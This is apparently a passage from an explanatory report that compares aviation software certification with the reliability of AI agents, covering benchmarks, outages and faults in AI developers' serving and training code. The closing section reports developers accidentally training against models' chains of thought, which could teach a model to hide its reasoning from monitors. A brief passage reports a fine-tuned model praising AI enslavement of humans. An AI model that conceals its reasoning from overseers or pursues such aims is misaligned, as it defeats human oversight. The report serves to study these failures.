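| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor reaches a dangerous level once every ten years, and the owner will tolerate at most one explosion every 50,000 years. The emergency shutdown may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so it needs SIL 3.

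The numbers in both tables apply to hazards and to whole safety functions, including the hardware. DO-178C gives the software itself no failure probability. Its objectives only concern whether the software is correct, so the first row does not mean that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. IEC 61508 treats software similarly. It recommends techniques more strongly at higher levels, and formal methods, for example, are "highly recommended" only at SIL 4. Both standards use levels in place of a measured failure rate, which nobody can obtain because the tests would take far too long.

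Rushby calls this a conundrum: why should more evidence of correctness mean fewer failures? His answer builds on earlier work by Littlewood, Strigini and others, and uses the idea that software might be *perfect*, meaning that it would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. Perfect software can't fail, so

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

Regulators of nuclear protection systems assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1. They use random tests to show that the second factor, the chance that imperfect software fails, is below one in a thousand. By the rule of three, this takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If they accepted that careful development gave even a 90% chance of perfection, about 300 such runs would support the same claim. Aviation instead sets the second factor to 1, so the development process has to bring the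 chance of imperfection down to about one in a billion.

Rushby doubts that it does. He estimates from recorded incidents that recent aircraft software fails at around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. He also thinks it plausible that extensive testing on complete aircraft keeps the second factor below one in a thousand. On those figures, Level A leaves about a one in 10,000 chance of imperfection. He admits to taking shortcuts in this calculation, and the inputs are educated guesses. But even if Level A does a hundred times better than he estimates, the chance of imperfection is one in a million, still a thousand times too high for the objectives to meet the target without help from testing.

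### The strictest coverage test

Only Level A requires a level of test coverage called *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. A decision is a true-or-false expression that controls what the program does next, and its conditions are the simple true-or-false parts that make it up. Under MC/DC, the tests must make every decision and every condition both true and false at some point, and must show that each condition can change its decision's outcome by itself.

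The thrust reverser rule has the form "A and (B or C)", where A means that the pilot has selected reverse thrust, B that the landing gear is carrying weight and C that the wheels are spinning. Three conditions have 2³ = 8 combinations, but four tests are enough.

| Test | A: selected | B: weight on gear | C: wheels spinning | Reverse thrust permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
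| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and give different results, so A affects the result by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. If a programmer forgot the wheels and wrote "A and B", test 4 would expose the mistake. Testing to Level B might miss it, because tests 1 and 2 already produce both outcomes of the decision.

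The four tests don't catch every error. If the programmer had written an "or" that means "one or the other but not both", all four would still pass, but the software would block reverse thrust whenever the gear was carrying weight and the wheels were spinning, as they are on every normal landing. No set of four tests that meets the criterion includes this combination. In practice, a tester who worked from the requirement would surely try a normal landing, which is a good reason to write tests from the requirements and use coverage to check them.

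A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to try every combination. For 36 independent conditions, that is 37 tests instead of 69 billion, and running all 69 billion would take 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Decisions that large exist but are very rare. Hayhurst and colleagues report that the Level A software of five airborne units contained about 20,000 true-or-false expressions. About 81% of these had a single condition, for which MC/DC requires nothing beyond the Level B test, and only 77 had more than ten conditions. Most of the extra work must therefore come from a fairly small part of the code.

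### What certification costs

Public figures on the cost of certification are scarce. Rushby notes that companies do not publish their internal data, and no company has much reason to pay for the cleanest comparison, building the same product with and without the certification evidence.

Much of the available evidence on cost is opinion. The National Research Council cites a survey in which 75% of respondents called the cost and time of MC/DC "substantial" or "nearly prohibitive". The survey had a good response rate of 72%, but it asked the people who bear the cost, and these answers don't show how much money they spent. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, also report that many developers consider the cost exorbitant, but attribute some of the difficulty to how little had been written about the method.

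In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) measured the effort of meeting the MC/DC criterion for about 6,000 lines of code that control which way a small scientific satellite points. They first ran tests based on what the software should do, then added more until they met the criterion. The coverage work took about 40% of all testing time, so it added roughly two thirds to the time the first tests had needed. The measurement comes from one small program that never went through certification, and it covers only testing.

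The best public figure for delay comes from software security, where Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security. According to the National Research Council, the evaluation cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after release. A member of the Council's committee had worked on the evaluation at Microsoft, so the account is first-hand, but it comes from a company that disliked the scheme.

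Totals for whole projects are larger but harder to interpret. In 2005, government auditors were tracking 16 major FAA projects to modernise air traffic control and related systems. Eleven were over budget by a total of more than $5.6 billion, and nine were between two and twelve years late, mainly because of software. These figures combine the costs of assurance, poor management and changing plans. The Space Shuttle's $250 or more per line per year likewise covers everything its programmers and testers did. None of this evidence shows that certification generally multiplies the cost of software by a particular factor.

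### Do the standards work?

Aviation software has an excellent safety record. Rushby wrote in 2012 that nobody had blamed a crash in passenger service on a software error, although there had been one accident with serious injuries and several alarming incidents. Software has also saved many lives. Crashes in which pilots mistakenly flew sound aircraft into the ground used to account for half of all aviation deaths, and warning systems that depend on software have largely ended them.

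The National Research Council accepted the safety record but denied that it justifies the process, because the record doesn't show that every objective in DO-178B is necessary or worth its cost. The Council's main evidence was a study by Andy German and Gavin Mooney, who analysed software that had passed at Level A or Level B. They found no discernible difference between the two levels in the number of remaining faults, many of which were serious. Since the main difference between the levels is MC/DC, the Council concluded that MC/DC, at least as applied there, does not make developers much more likely to find serious faults. In the survey, 59% of respondents said that MC/DC rarely revealed errors, and 12% said it never did.

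The comparison between levels is weaker than it looks because programs were not assigned to Level A or B at random. If Level A functions tend to be harder to program, they would have had more faults to begin with, and an equal number at the end would mean the extra work had helped.

Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist who led the Council's study, developed the criticism in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009). He pointed out that burdensome processes are associated with more dependable software, even though there is little evidence that they achieve their purpose. He attributed this to the meticulous, risk-averse people whom companies with strict processes attract and reward. The Council likewise thought that much of the benefit of DO-178B might come from the safety culture it encourages. Jackson wanted developers to provide direct evidence that a system has its critical properties,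 and to be free to choose their methods.

Defenders of the standards can point to Dupuy and Leveson's study, in which tests added for MC/DC found important errors that the ordinary tests had missed. A weaker coverage criterion would also have missed some of them. Much of the code that the ordinary tests had never exercised was there to handle problems such as a failed magnetic sensor. Such code is hard to reach by testing normal operation. These results are good evidence against the claim that MC/DC finds nothing, but they don't show that it is the cheapest way to find such errors.

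A second reply is that the process serves unstated purposes. Rushby observes that MC/DC forces engineers to write very detailed requirements, because tests based on vague ones would never reach every branch of the code. It also exposes unreachable code. A company that replaced it with a cheaper method of thorough testing might lose these benefits without noticing. The industry seems content with the standard, though its businesses are built around it. *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), from the toolmaker AdaCore, says DO-178B had struck the right balance between effort and confidence, so the new version aimed to improve it "without raising the bar".

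The Common Criteria show that certification can also fail. Even before any evaluation, Windows Server 2003 had about half the rate of critical security holes that Windows 2000 had. Microsoft attributed the improvement to its own measures, such as automatic code analysis, which dealt with errors at a level the evaluators didn't examine. The Common Criteria concentrate on security features such as access control, but attackers look for weaknesses anywhere in the product. Aviation has an advantage because investigators examine every accident and the lessons go into the next version of the rules. It also has few manufacturers, most with long experience, and its products change slowly.

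Aviation's system as a whole appears to work, but nobody knows how much of its success is due to DO-178C. An industry that copied the standard's objectives without aviation's investigators, experienced engineers and slow pace of change should not expect the same safety record.

### What certification misses

Critics and defenders largely agree that little of the remaining danger comes from coding errors. Rushby reports that essentially all failures of flight software come from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. Jackson cites an analysis in which coding errors caused only 3% of fatal accidents attributed to software.

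In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain. By Jackson's simplified account, its software was required to block reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning, because turning wheels meant that the aircraft was on the ground. The tyres slid on a film of water instead of turning, so the software blocked reverse thrust, as required, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Test 3 in the table above has the same weakness. Its expected answer is "no" when there is no weight on the gear and the wheels are not spinning. That is right in the air, but on a wet runway code can meet the requirement, pass the test and still give the wrong answer.

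The same pattern occurred on a much larger scale with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were bigger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor reported too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS could at first move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, but Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speed.

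Boeing's hazard analysis had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, and it did not raise the classification when it made MCAS more powerful. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe therefore didn't apply, and MCAS took its reading from one sensor at a time. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that when Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator, it left out the faulty sensor and the many alarms it would set off. A House of Representatives committee reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

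In October 2018 an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave a reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS, part of the aircraft's flight-control software, pushed the nose down more than twenty times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure. The two accidents killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX for about twenty months.

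MCAS did what its requirements specified in both accidents. The accidents still count as software failures if the definition includes inadequate specifications, so the claim that software has never caused an airliner to crash holds only if such errors are excluded. The 737 MAX also had an ordinary software fault. An alert that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the aircraft, because the software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020.

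A stricter software level would probably not have prevented the crashes. Level A would have brought more tests and more independent reviewers, but they would all have checked the code against the same mistaken requirement. A classification of "catastrophic" would have helped, though, by ruling out a design that one bad sensor could defeat. The mistake was in an early judgement about how pilots would behave, and each later step relied on it.

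Seven years before the first crash, Rushby proposed two safeguards against flawed requirements. One was to analyze the requirements themselves mathematically. The other was a simple, separate monitor that checks a safety rule while the system runs and shuts off a function that breaks it, so the system loses that function instead of acting dangerously. Boeing's repair followed a similar principle. MCAS now compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilot can pull it up.

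## How does the reliability of AI systems compare with that of conventional software?

Most conventional software gives the same output whenever it runs on the same input, except where its behaviour depends on timing. An engineer who runs the thrust reverser tests twice on the same code therefore expects the same results both times. An AI model, however, can fail on an input that it handled correctly a minute earlier.

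Part of this variation is deliberate. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can often set the software to always pick the most likely word instead. Rabanser and colleagues did so wherever a model allowed it, but results still varied from run to run. One reason is that computers round numbers, so a total can depend on the order of addition. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A busy server may add numbers in a different order from a quiet one. When two words are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one is picked, and that choice affects everything the model writes afterwards.

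No single number can compare the two kinds of software, because engineers state the reliability of flight software per hour of flight, while researchers state that of an AI agent per task, on a chosen set of tasks that were often picked because they were hard. Rabanser and colleagues add that the classical definition of reliability needs an agreed meaning of failure, a known pattern of use and fixed operating conditions, and that agents lack all three. It is unclear, for instance, whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result by a forbidden route. It is more useful to ask separately whether a service responds, how often it completes a task, whether it can do so again, and how much harm its failures cause.

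### Availability

Availability is the share of time during which a service responds. It is the easiest of these comparisons because the AI companies publish their own figures, which cover periods of about 90 days. (An API is the connection through which other companies' programs use a model.)

| Service | Earlier in 2026 | Early September 2026 | Downtime in 90 days at the September rate |
|---|---|---|---|
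| OpenAI APIs | 99.99% (to March) | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| ChatGPT | 99.91% (to March) | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| Claude API | 99.17% (to June) | 99.5% | 10.8 hours |
| claude.ai | 98.82% (to June) | 99.4% | 13 hours |

The September figures come from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, which took them from the companies' status pages, and the earlier ones come from OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic (2026). The Claude API's availability had been even lower in the spring. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put it at about 99.05% for the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, and called this substandard for a service to businesses.

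The large cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google promise to keep virtual machines available for 99.99% of each month if the customer spreads them over separate data centres. That allows about 13 minutes of downtime in 90 days, and the September figures for the AI services are between 6 and 60 times as high. However, a company that breaks this promise only owes the customer a refund, and ordinary services vary widely in practice. GitHub, where programmers store code, had four or five incidents a month and the payments company Stripe had almost none, according to Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026*. OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July and 19 in August, according to Notebookcheck, but companies differ in what they count as an incident.

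The model itself probably does not cause most of this downtime. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents at services that run language models into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the program that runs the model, and operations, all of which lie outside the model's learned parameters. Anthropic reported 100.0% availability for its separate government service over the same 90 days in which claude.ai had 99.36%, which also suggests that the models can run without interruption when the systems around them do. Faults in ordinary cloud software can also disrupt an AI service. In November 2026, a fault at Microsoft stopped Anthropic's Claude from reading many customers' mail and calendars for about a day.

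The percentages are limited evidence of reliability. The companies calculate them from their own records and average them over all customers and models. More importantly, a service counts as available when it responds, even if the response is wrong.

### Success on a single attempt

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on 100 programming tasks in real software projects. Engineers who knew the code wrote each task as a request, typically about 150 words long, and solved it themselves to show that it was possible. Their solutions changed a median of 471 lines. Models received partial credit for incomplete work. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the available marks, GPT-6 Astra earned 63.7%, and the other five models earned between 32% and 47%. The researchers picked these tasks because they were difficult for current models, so the scores don't show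 how often an agent will fail at everyday programming.

Results are similar for office work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tests AI agents on 507 tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, paying a refund or updating an insurance claim. The agent must talk to a simulated customer, follow several pages of company policy and change records through software tools. A program then checks that the agent made every required change and no others. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of its runs.

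This error rate is terrible by the standards of conventional software. The worst program in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on fewer than 1% of its inputs, and nobody would buy a booking system that got a third of its bookings wrong. But a booking system only changes the reservation it is told to change, while the agent has to work out from a conversation which reservation the customer means and whether the policy allows the change. Clerks do the same work and also make mistakes, so the fairer comparison for this kind of work is with a person. The comparison with software becomes relevant again once a company lets the agent operate the booking system unsupervised, because customers then get the agent's error rate however well the booking system works.

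### Success on every attempt

Suppose two agents each succeed 75% of the time. One always solves the same three-quarters of its tasks and fails the rest. The other has an independent 75% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Both would score about 75% on a benchmark that runs each task once. If each task is run four times, the consistent agent solves 75% of the tasks on all four runs, while the inconsistent one does so for only about 32% (0.75⁴). The consistent agent is much easier to use, because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and avoid giving it those.

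Rabanser and colleagues measured this difference as part of the broadest study of agent reliability so far. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research questions that require searching the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. Afterwards they asked each agent how confident it was in its work. They calculated twelve measures, in four groups, from the results.

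| Group | Measures | Change over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in their outcome, kinds of action, order of actions and cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions | Near the maximum for failures and formats, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for tasks that succeed, and a combined score | Better match with the success rate, mixed results in picking out failures |
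| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm this does | Fewer breaches |

For the outcome, they take the share p of runs in which an agent solves a given task, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it. The consistent agent in the example above therefore scores 1, and the inconsistent one, with p = 0.75 on every task, scores 0.25.

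Their main finding is that overall reliability improved only slightly in 24 months, even though accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because more capable models can attempt a task in more ways. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Most coped well when a tool failed, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently.

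The overall score probably understates the rate of progress. Only a ninth of it depends on whether repeated runs end in the same outcome. Two ninths depend on whether the agent takes similar steps at a similar cost, which many users won't care about. Another two ninths depend on how well the agent handles tool failures and data formats, where most models were already too close to the maximum to gain much. Still, outcome consistency on its own was low even in the newest models, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on the weights.

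The researchers acknowledge several other limits. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of real work, and they ran each with only one set of surrounding software. They used another language model to judge safety, which can make mistakes, and their choice of measures was partly subjective. Switching off random word choice may also have made the agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

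Published failure rates for AI systems also include some failures caused by errors in the benchmarks. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Agents looked better on these, especially in predictability, because an agent that confidently solves a task but is marked wrong appears overconfident. Vrdoljak and colleagues cite a similar audit by OpenAI, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined from a popular programming benchmark.

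### Newer models

The study covers models up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Li and colleagues tested some of these later models, running each office task 20 times.

| Model | Average success per run | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Share of successes on tasks it always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 80% |
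| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

The last column is the third divided by the second, and shows how closely a model resembles the consistent agent in the example. If Opus 5 had an independent 66.5% chance on every task, it would solve about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. It solved 47.5% that consistently, so most of its failures fall on a particular set of tasks. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in late 2025, was much less consistent than Astra, which followed in September 2026. This improvement is bigger than Rabanser and colleagues' results would suggest, though it comes from a single benchmark.

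Other benchmarks give different estimates of the size of the problem. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long sequences of dependent requests to other programs, ran 19 models five times on 467 tasks. For the best models, the share of tasks solved in all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average score, while for one small model it was 26.3 points below. But in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a programming benchmark, models typically solved a third to a half as many tasks in all three runs as they solved at least once. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a version of Claude Sonnet solved 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 every time. On Vrdoljak and colleagues' 100 hard programming tasks, Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 and Opus 5.5 on nine, although Opus 5.5 had the higher average score.

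The differences may come from the kind of work. An agent has fewer choices to make when it sends a sequence of requests to other programs than when it is given a vague request to change a large program. Rabanser and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why agents did better on τ-bench than on GAIA.

### How bad the failures are

Success rates count all failures equally, regardless of the harm they do. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time, one of which sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder while the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents. In their customer service tests, recent models broke the rules less often than older ones, and most breaches did little or moderate harm. The most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

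Tests of this size can't rule out rare disasters. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs, and by the rule of three, even a perfect record would be compatible with a serious breach in 2.3% of cases. That figure is optimistic, because repeating the same 26 tasks provides less evidence than running 130 different ones. Nobody has evidence about AI agents on anything like the scale of aviation's billion-hour target.

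Agents' failures can also be hard to notice. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally, with no crash or error message, after the agent had made changes that the database accepted. The researchers detected these failures only because they knew what the records should have contained. Conventional software can fail silently too, but a crash is at least easy to notice, whereas a company whose agent refunds the wrong order may not find out until a customer complains.

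### Long tasks

Small error rates add up when a task has many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would have to get 99.99% of its steps right. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, point out that some of an agent's actions are irreversible, and that when several agents work together, one agent's small mistake can spread to the others.

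But agents do correct some of their errors. A programming agent can run its code, see that it fails and try something else. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' tests, the median run took between 33 and 166 steps, depending on the model. If each step succeeded 99% of the time and no errors were corrected, runs of those lengths would succeed 72% and 19% of the time, but the models that took more steps didn't score systematically worse. This is only a rough check, because steps vary in size. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless says that leading systems still struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

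METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how task length affects their success rates. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each model's success rate against the time people need. A model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which its curve passes those rates. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at about 14.5 hours for 50% and 63 minutes for 80%, so requiring the higher success rate shortened the tasks by a factor of about 14. For GPT-4, from 2023, the horizons were about four minutes for 50% and 37 seconds for 80%, a factor of between six and seven.

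A constant error rate can't explain such a steep drop. If Opus 4.6 were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its probability of completing a t-hour task would be 0.5^(t/14.5), which falls to 80% at about 4.7 hours rather than at 63 minutes. So it must be failing some fairly short tasks for reasons largely unrelated to their length, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that strong models' failures cluster on particular tasks.

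The same curve gives a rough estimate of how short tasks would have to be to meet stricter reliability requirements. METR assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles. Going from 50% to 80% took 3.8 halvings of the length. On that assumption, going from 50% to 99% would take about 12.6, which would reduce 14.5 hours to roughly nine seconds. That figure is an extrapolation far outside the range where the curve is well tested, not a measurement, and a few badly designed short tasks could account for much of the drop. Still, it shows why a long 50% horizon is a poor guide to whether an agent can be left unattended.

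METR's estimates of 50% time horizons are also uncertain. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to a fifth. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable because its set has too few long tasks. A one-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do every job that takes a person an hour, since METR's tasks are tidier than most work and easier to mark.

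### Why faults in a model resist repair

Suppose a model miscalculates one refund in ten when a customer cancels part of an order. The developer has no faulty line of code to correct, so they train the model further or add an instruction, and must then test whether the change worked. One correct answer is little evidence that it did, because the model already got nine in ten of these refunds right. Rejecting the old failure rate at 95% confidence takes 29 correct answers in a row, and even those show an improvement only for that kind of request in that wording.

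Further training can also change behaviour that the developer meant to leave alone. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of its programs that ran without any editing had fallen from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop occurred because the newer version put formatting marks around its code, which broke any software that expected the code alone. Other side effects go beyond formatting. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave dangerous advice. The same training had no such effect when the examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a lesson. A change to conventional code can have unexpected effects too, but engineers can read the change and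 trace which other parts of the program depend on it, which nobody can yet do reliably for the learned numbers in a model.

The most dependable fix is often to use conventional code for the task instead of the model. For example, a few lines of code can calculate a refund, so the model only has to identify refund requests. This works only for tasks that someone can specify exactly, which excludes much of what people want models for.

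All of a model's customers also share its weaknesses, just as three copies of one program share every fault. Conventional software can have this problem too, as the CrowdStrike outage showed, but a general-purpose model does far more kinds of work than a security program. A weakness in handling dates could affect a hospital's letters and an insurer's claims in the same week, without either knowing about the other's problem. Changing supplier may not help much, since coding agents from different vendors made many of the same mistakes when Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment. Changing supplier may not even protect against outages. On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours of each other, although nobody has confirmed a common cause. The advantage of sharing one model is that a successful repair reaches every customer at once.

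### Will better models, retries and checks close the gap?

An optimist would say these problems are temporary. Models keep improving, an agent that fails can try again, and other software can check its work.

Better models clearly improve reliability. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model which never made mistakes would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are too far from this for it to matter in practice. Newer results give somewhat more reason for optimism than their reply does. GPT-6 Astra is much more consistent than GPT-5.2 on office tasks, and METR's 80% horizon grew about a hundredfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Reliability on a fixed task has therefore risen a great deal. The gap persists partly because researchers replace tasks once models have mastered them, and users hand over harder work. A company that wants an agent for one routine job can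 benefit fully from the progress, provided it doesn't keep expanding the job.

**Retries** help an inconsistent agent. With three attempts and a perfect way to recognise success, the inconsistent agent in the earlier example succeeds with probability 1 − 0.25³, or 98.4%. The consistent agent stays at 75%, because it fails the same tasks each time. In a favourable case reported by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, compared with 52% in an average run. But they had a program that could check attempts against the right answer, and they reset the database before each attempt. *APIFlow-Bench* also objects to relying on retries, because an agent that acts on real systems can't repeat an action without consequences. For example, retrying doesn't reverse a refund already paid to the wrong customer.

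Some failures also recur however many times a task is retried. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests decisions in data analysis, ran each task three times. In one of its three task categories, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right on all three attempts, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. Retries will probably become less useful as models become more consistent, because more of the remaining failures will be ones that retrying doesn't fix.

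Checks can catch failures that retries don't. If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and a checker catches four-fifths of its errors, only 2% of the results are undetected errors. But good checkers are hard to find. When Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were on the customer service tasks, most models' answers were no better than chance at separating failures from successes. A company that sent only the doubtful cases to a human would have caught few of the errors. The results on GAIA were somewhat better. A second model can act as the checker, but it may share the first one's misunderstanding. Checking is easier in programming because an agent can run tests, though a project's existing tests can't show whether a new feature does what the customer wanted.

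Human review is currently the most common check, and it is why unreliable coding assistants are still useful. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a good assistant but unacceptable when working on its own. But review takes time, and a reviewer who has approved fifty correct results may not look closely at the next one.

The optimist's case is therefore strongest where a program can check the result and the agent's actions can be undone. Even there, an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt can bring its failure rate below one in 10,000 with seven attempts only if the attempts fail independently and the checker never errs. Knight and Leveson found that programs written by different people did not fail independently, and repeated attempts by one model have much more in common than those programs did.

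## What has gone wrong in the software that AI developers write and run?

The checks and restrictions that make up for a model's errors are conventional software. So is the code that trains the model, tests it before release and serves it to customers. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of faults in this code. Many of the faults had causes as ordinary as that of the CrowdStrike outage, such as a wrong setting or an assumption that nobody checked.

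### Serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the software that runs the models. The last column of the table is a judgement made in hindsight.

| Fault | Duration | Effect | A check that might have caught it |
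|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long documents | 5 August to 4 September, when the repair began to roll out | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and to 16% in the worst hour | A running count of requests that reach the wrong type of server |
| A wrong setting made very unlikely words likely | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | A test for characters from the wrong script |
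| New code for picking each word exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions | Late August to 4 September for one model and 12 September for another | The most probable word sometimes dropped out of consideration | A comparison with the same calculation on another type of processor |

The compiler fault had the longest history, starting in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most probable word and wrote a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a second fault, in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable words. Whether the failures appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic now uses the exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

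Anthropic had run benchmarks and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first, but the benchmarks were too noisy to show the problem. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly. On a 500-question benchmark, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server and every one of them failed, the score would fall by only 0.64 points. The benchmark would need more than 15,000 questions for that drop to reach two standard errors. The real drop was probably even smaller, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

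The faults were in conventional code, but Anthropic was looking for them by examining the model's answers, which vary even without a fault. Counting misdirected requests would have needed no statistics. Anthropic has since added the test for stray characters and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

### Faults in training

Developers now train models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. Each task needs an *environment*, made up of the files and tools the model works with and the code that scores the result. A fault in an environment can train the model to behave wrongly, even if it doesn't cause a crash.

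Two such faults involved the *chain of thought*, the working that a model writes out before it acts. Developers scan this text for signs of misbehaviour. They try to keep it away from the software that scores the model in training, because a model that is rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to hide what it is really doing. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, describes both faults in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. One technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought of Claude Mythos Preview to the scoring software, and went unnoticed for so long that it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number in Opus 4.6, and Redwood argued that Anthropic should have reworked its development process at that point.

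OpenAI made the same kind of mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI discovered the mistake by building an automatic detector and applying it to past training runs. A simple safeguard would be a check that blocks the marking of any attempt whose chain of thought is visible to the marker. It would also have helped to search for similar faults after each discovery, as the Space Shuttle programmers did.

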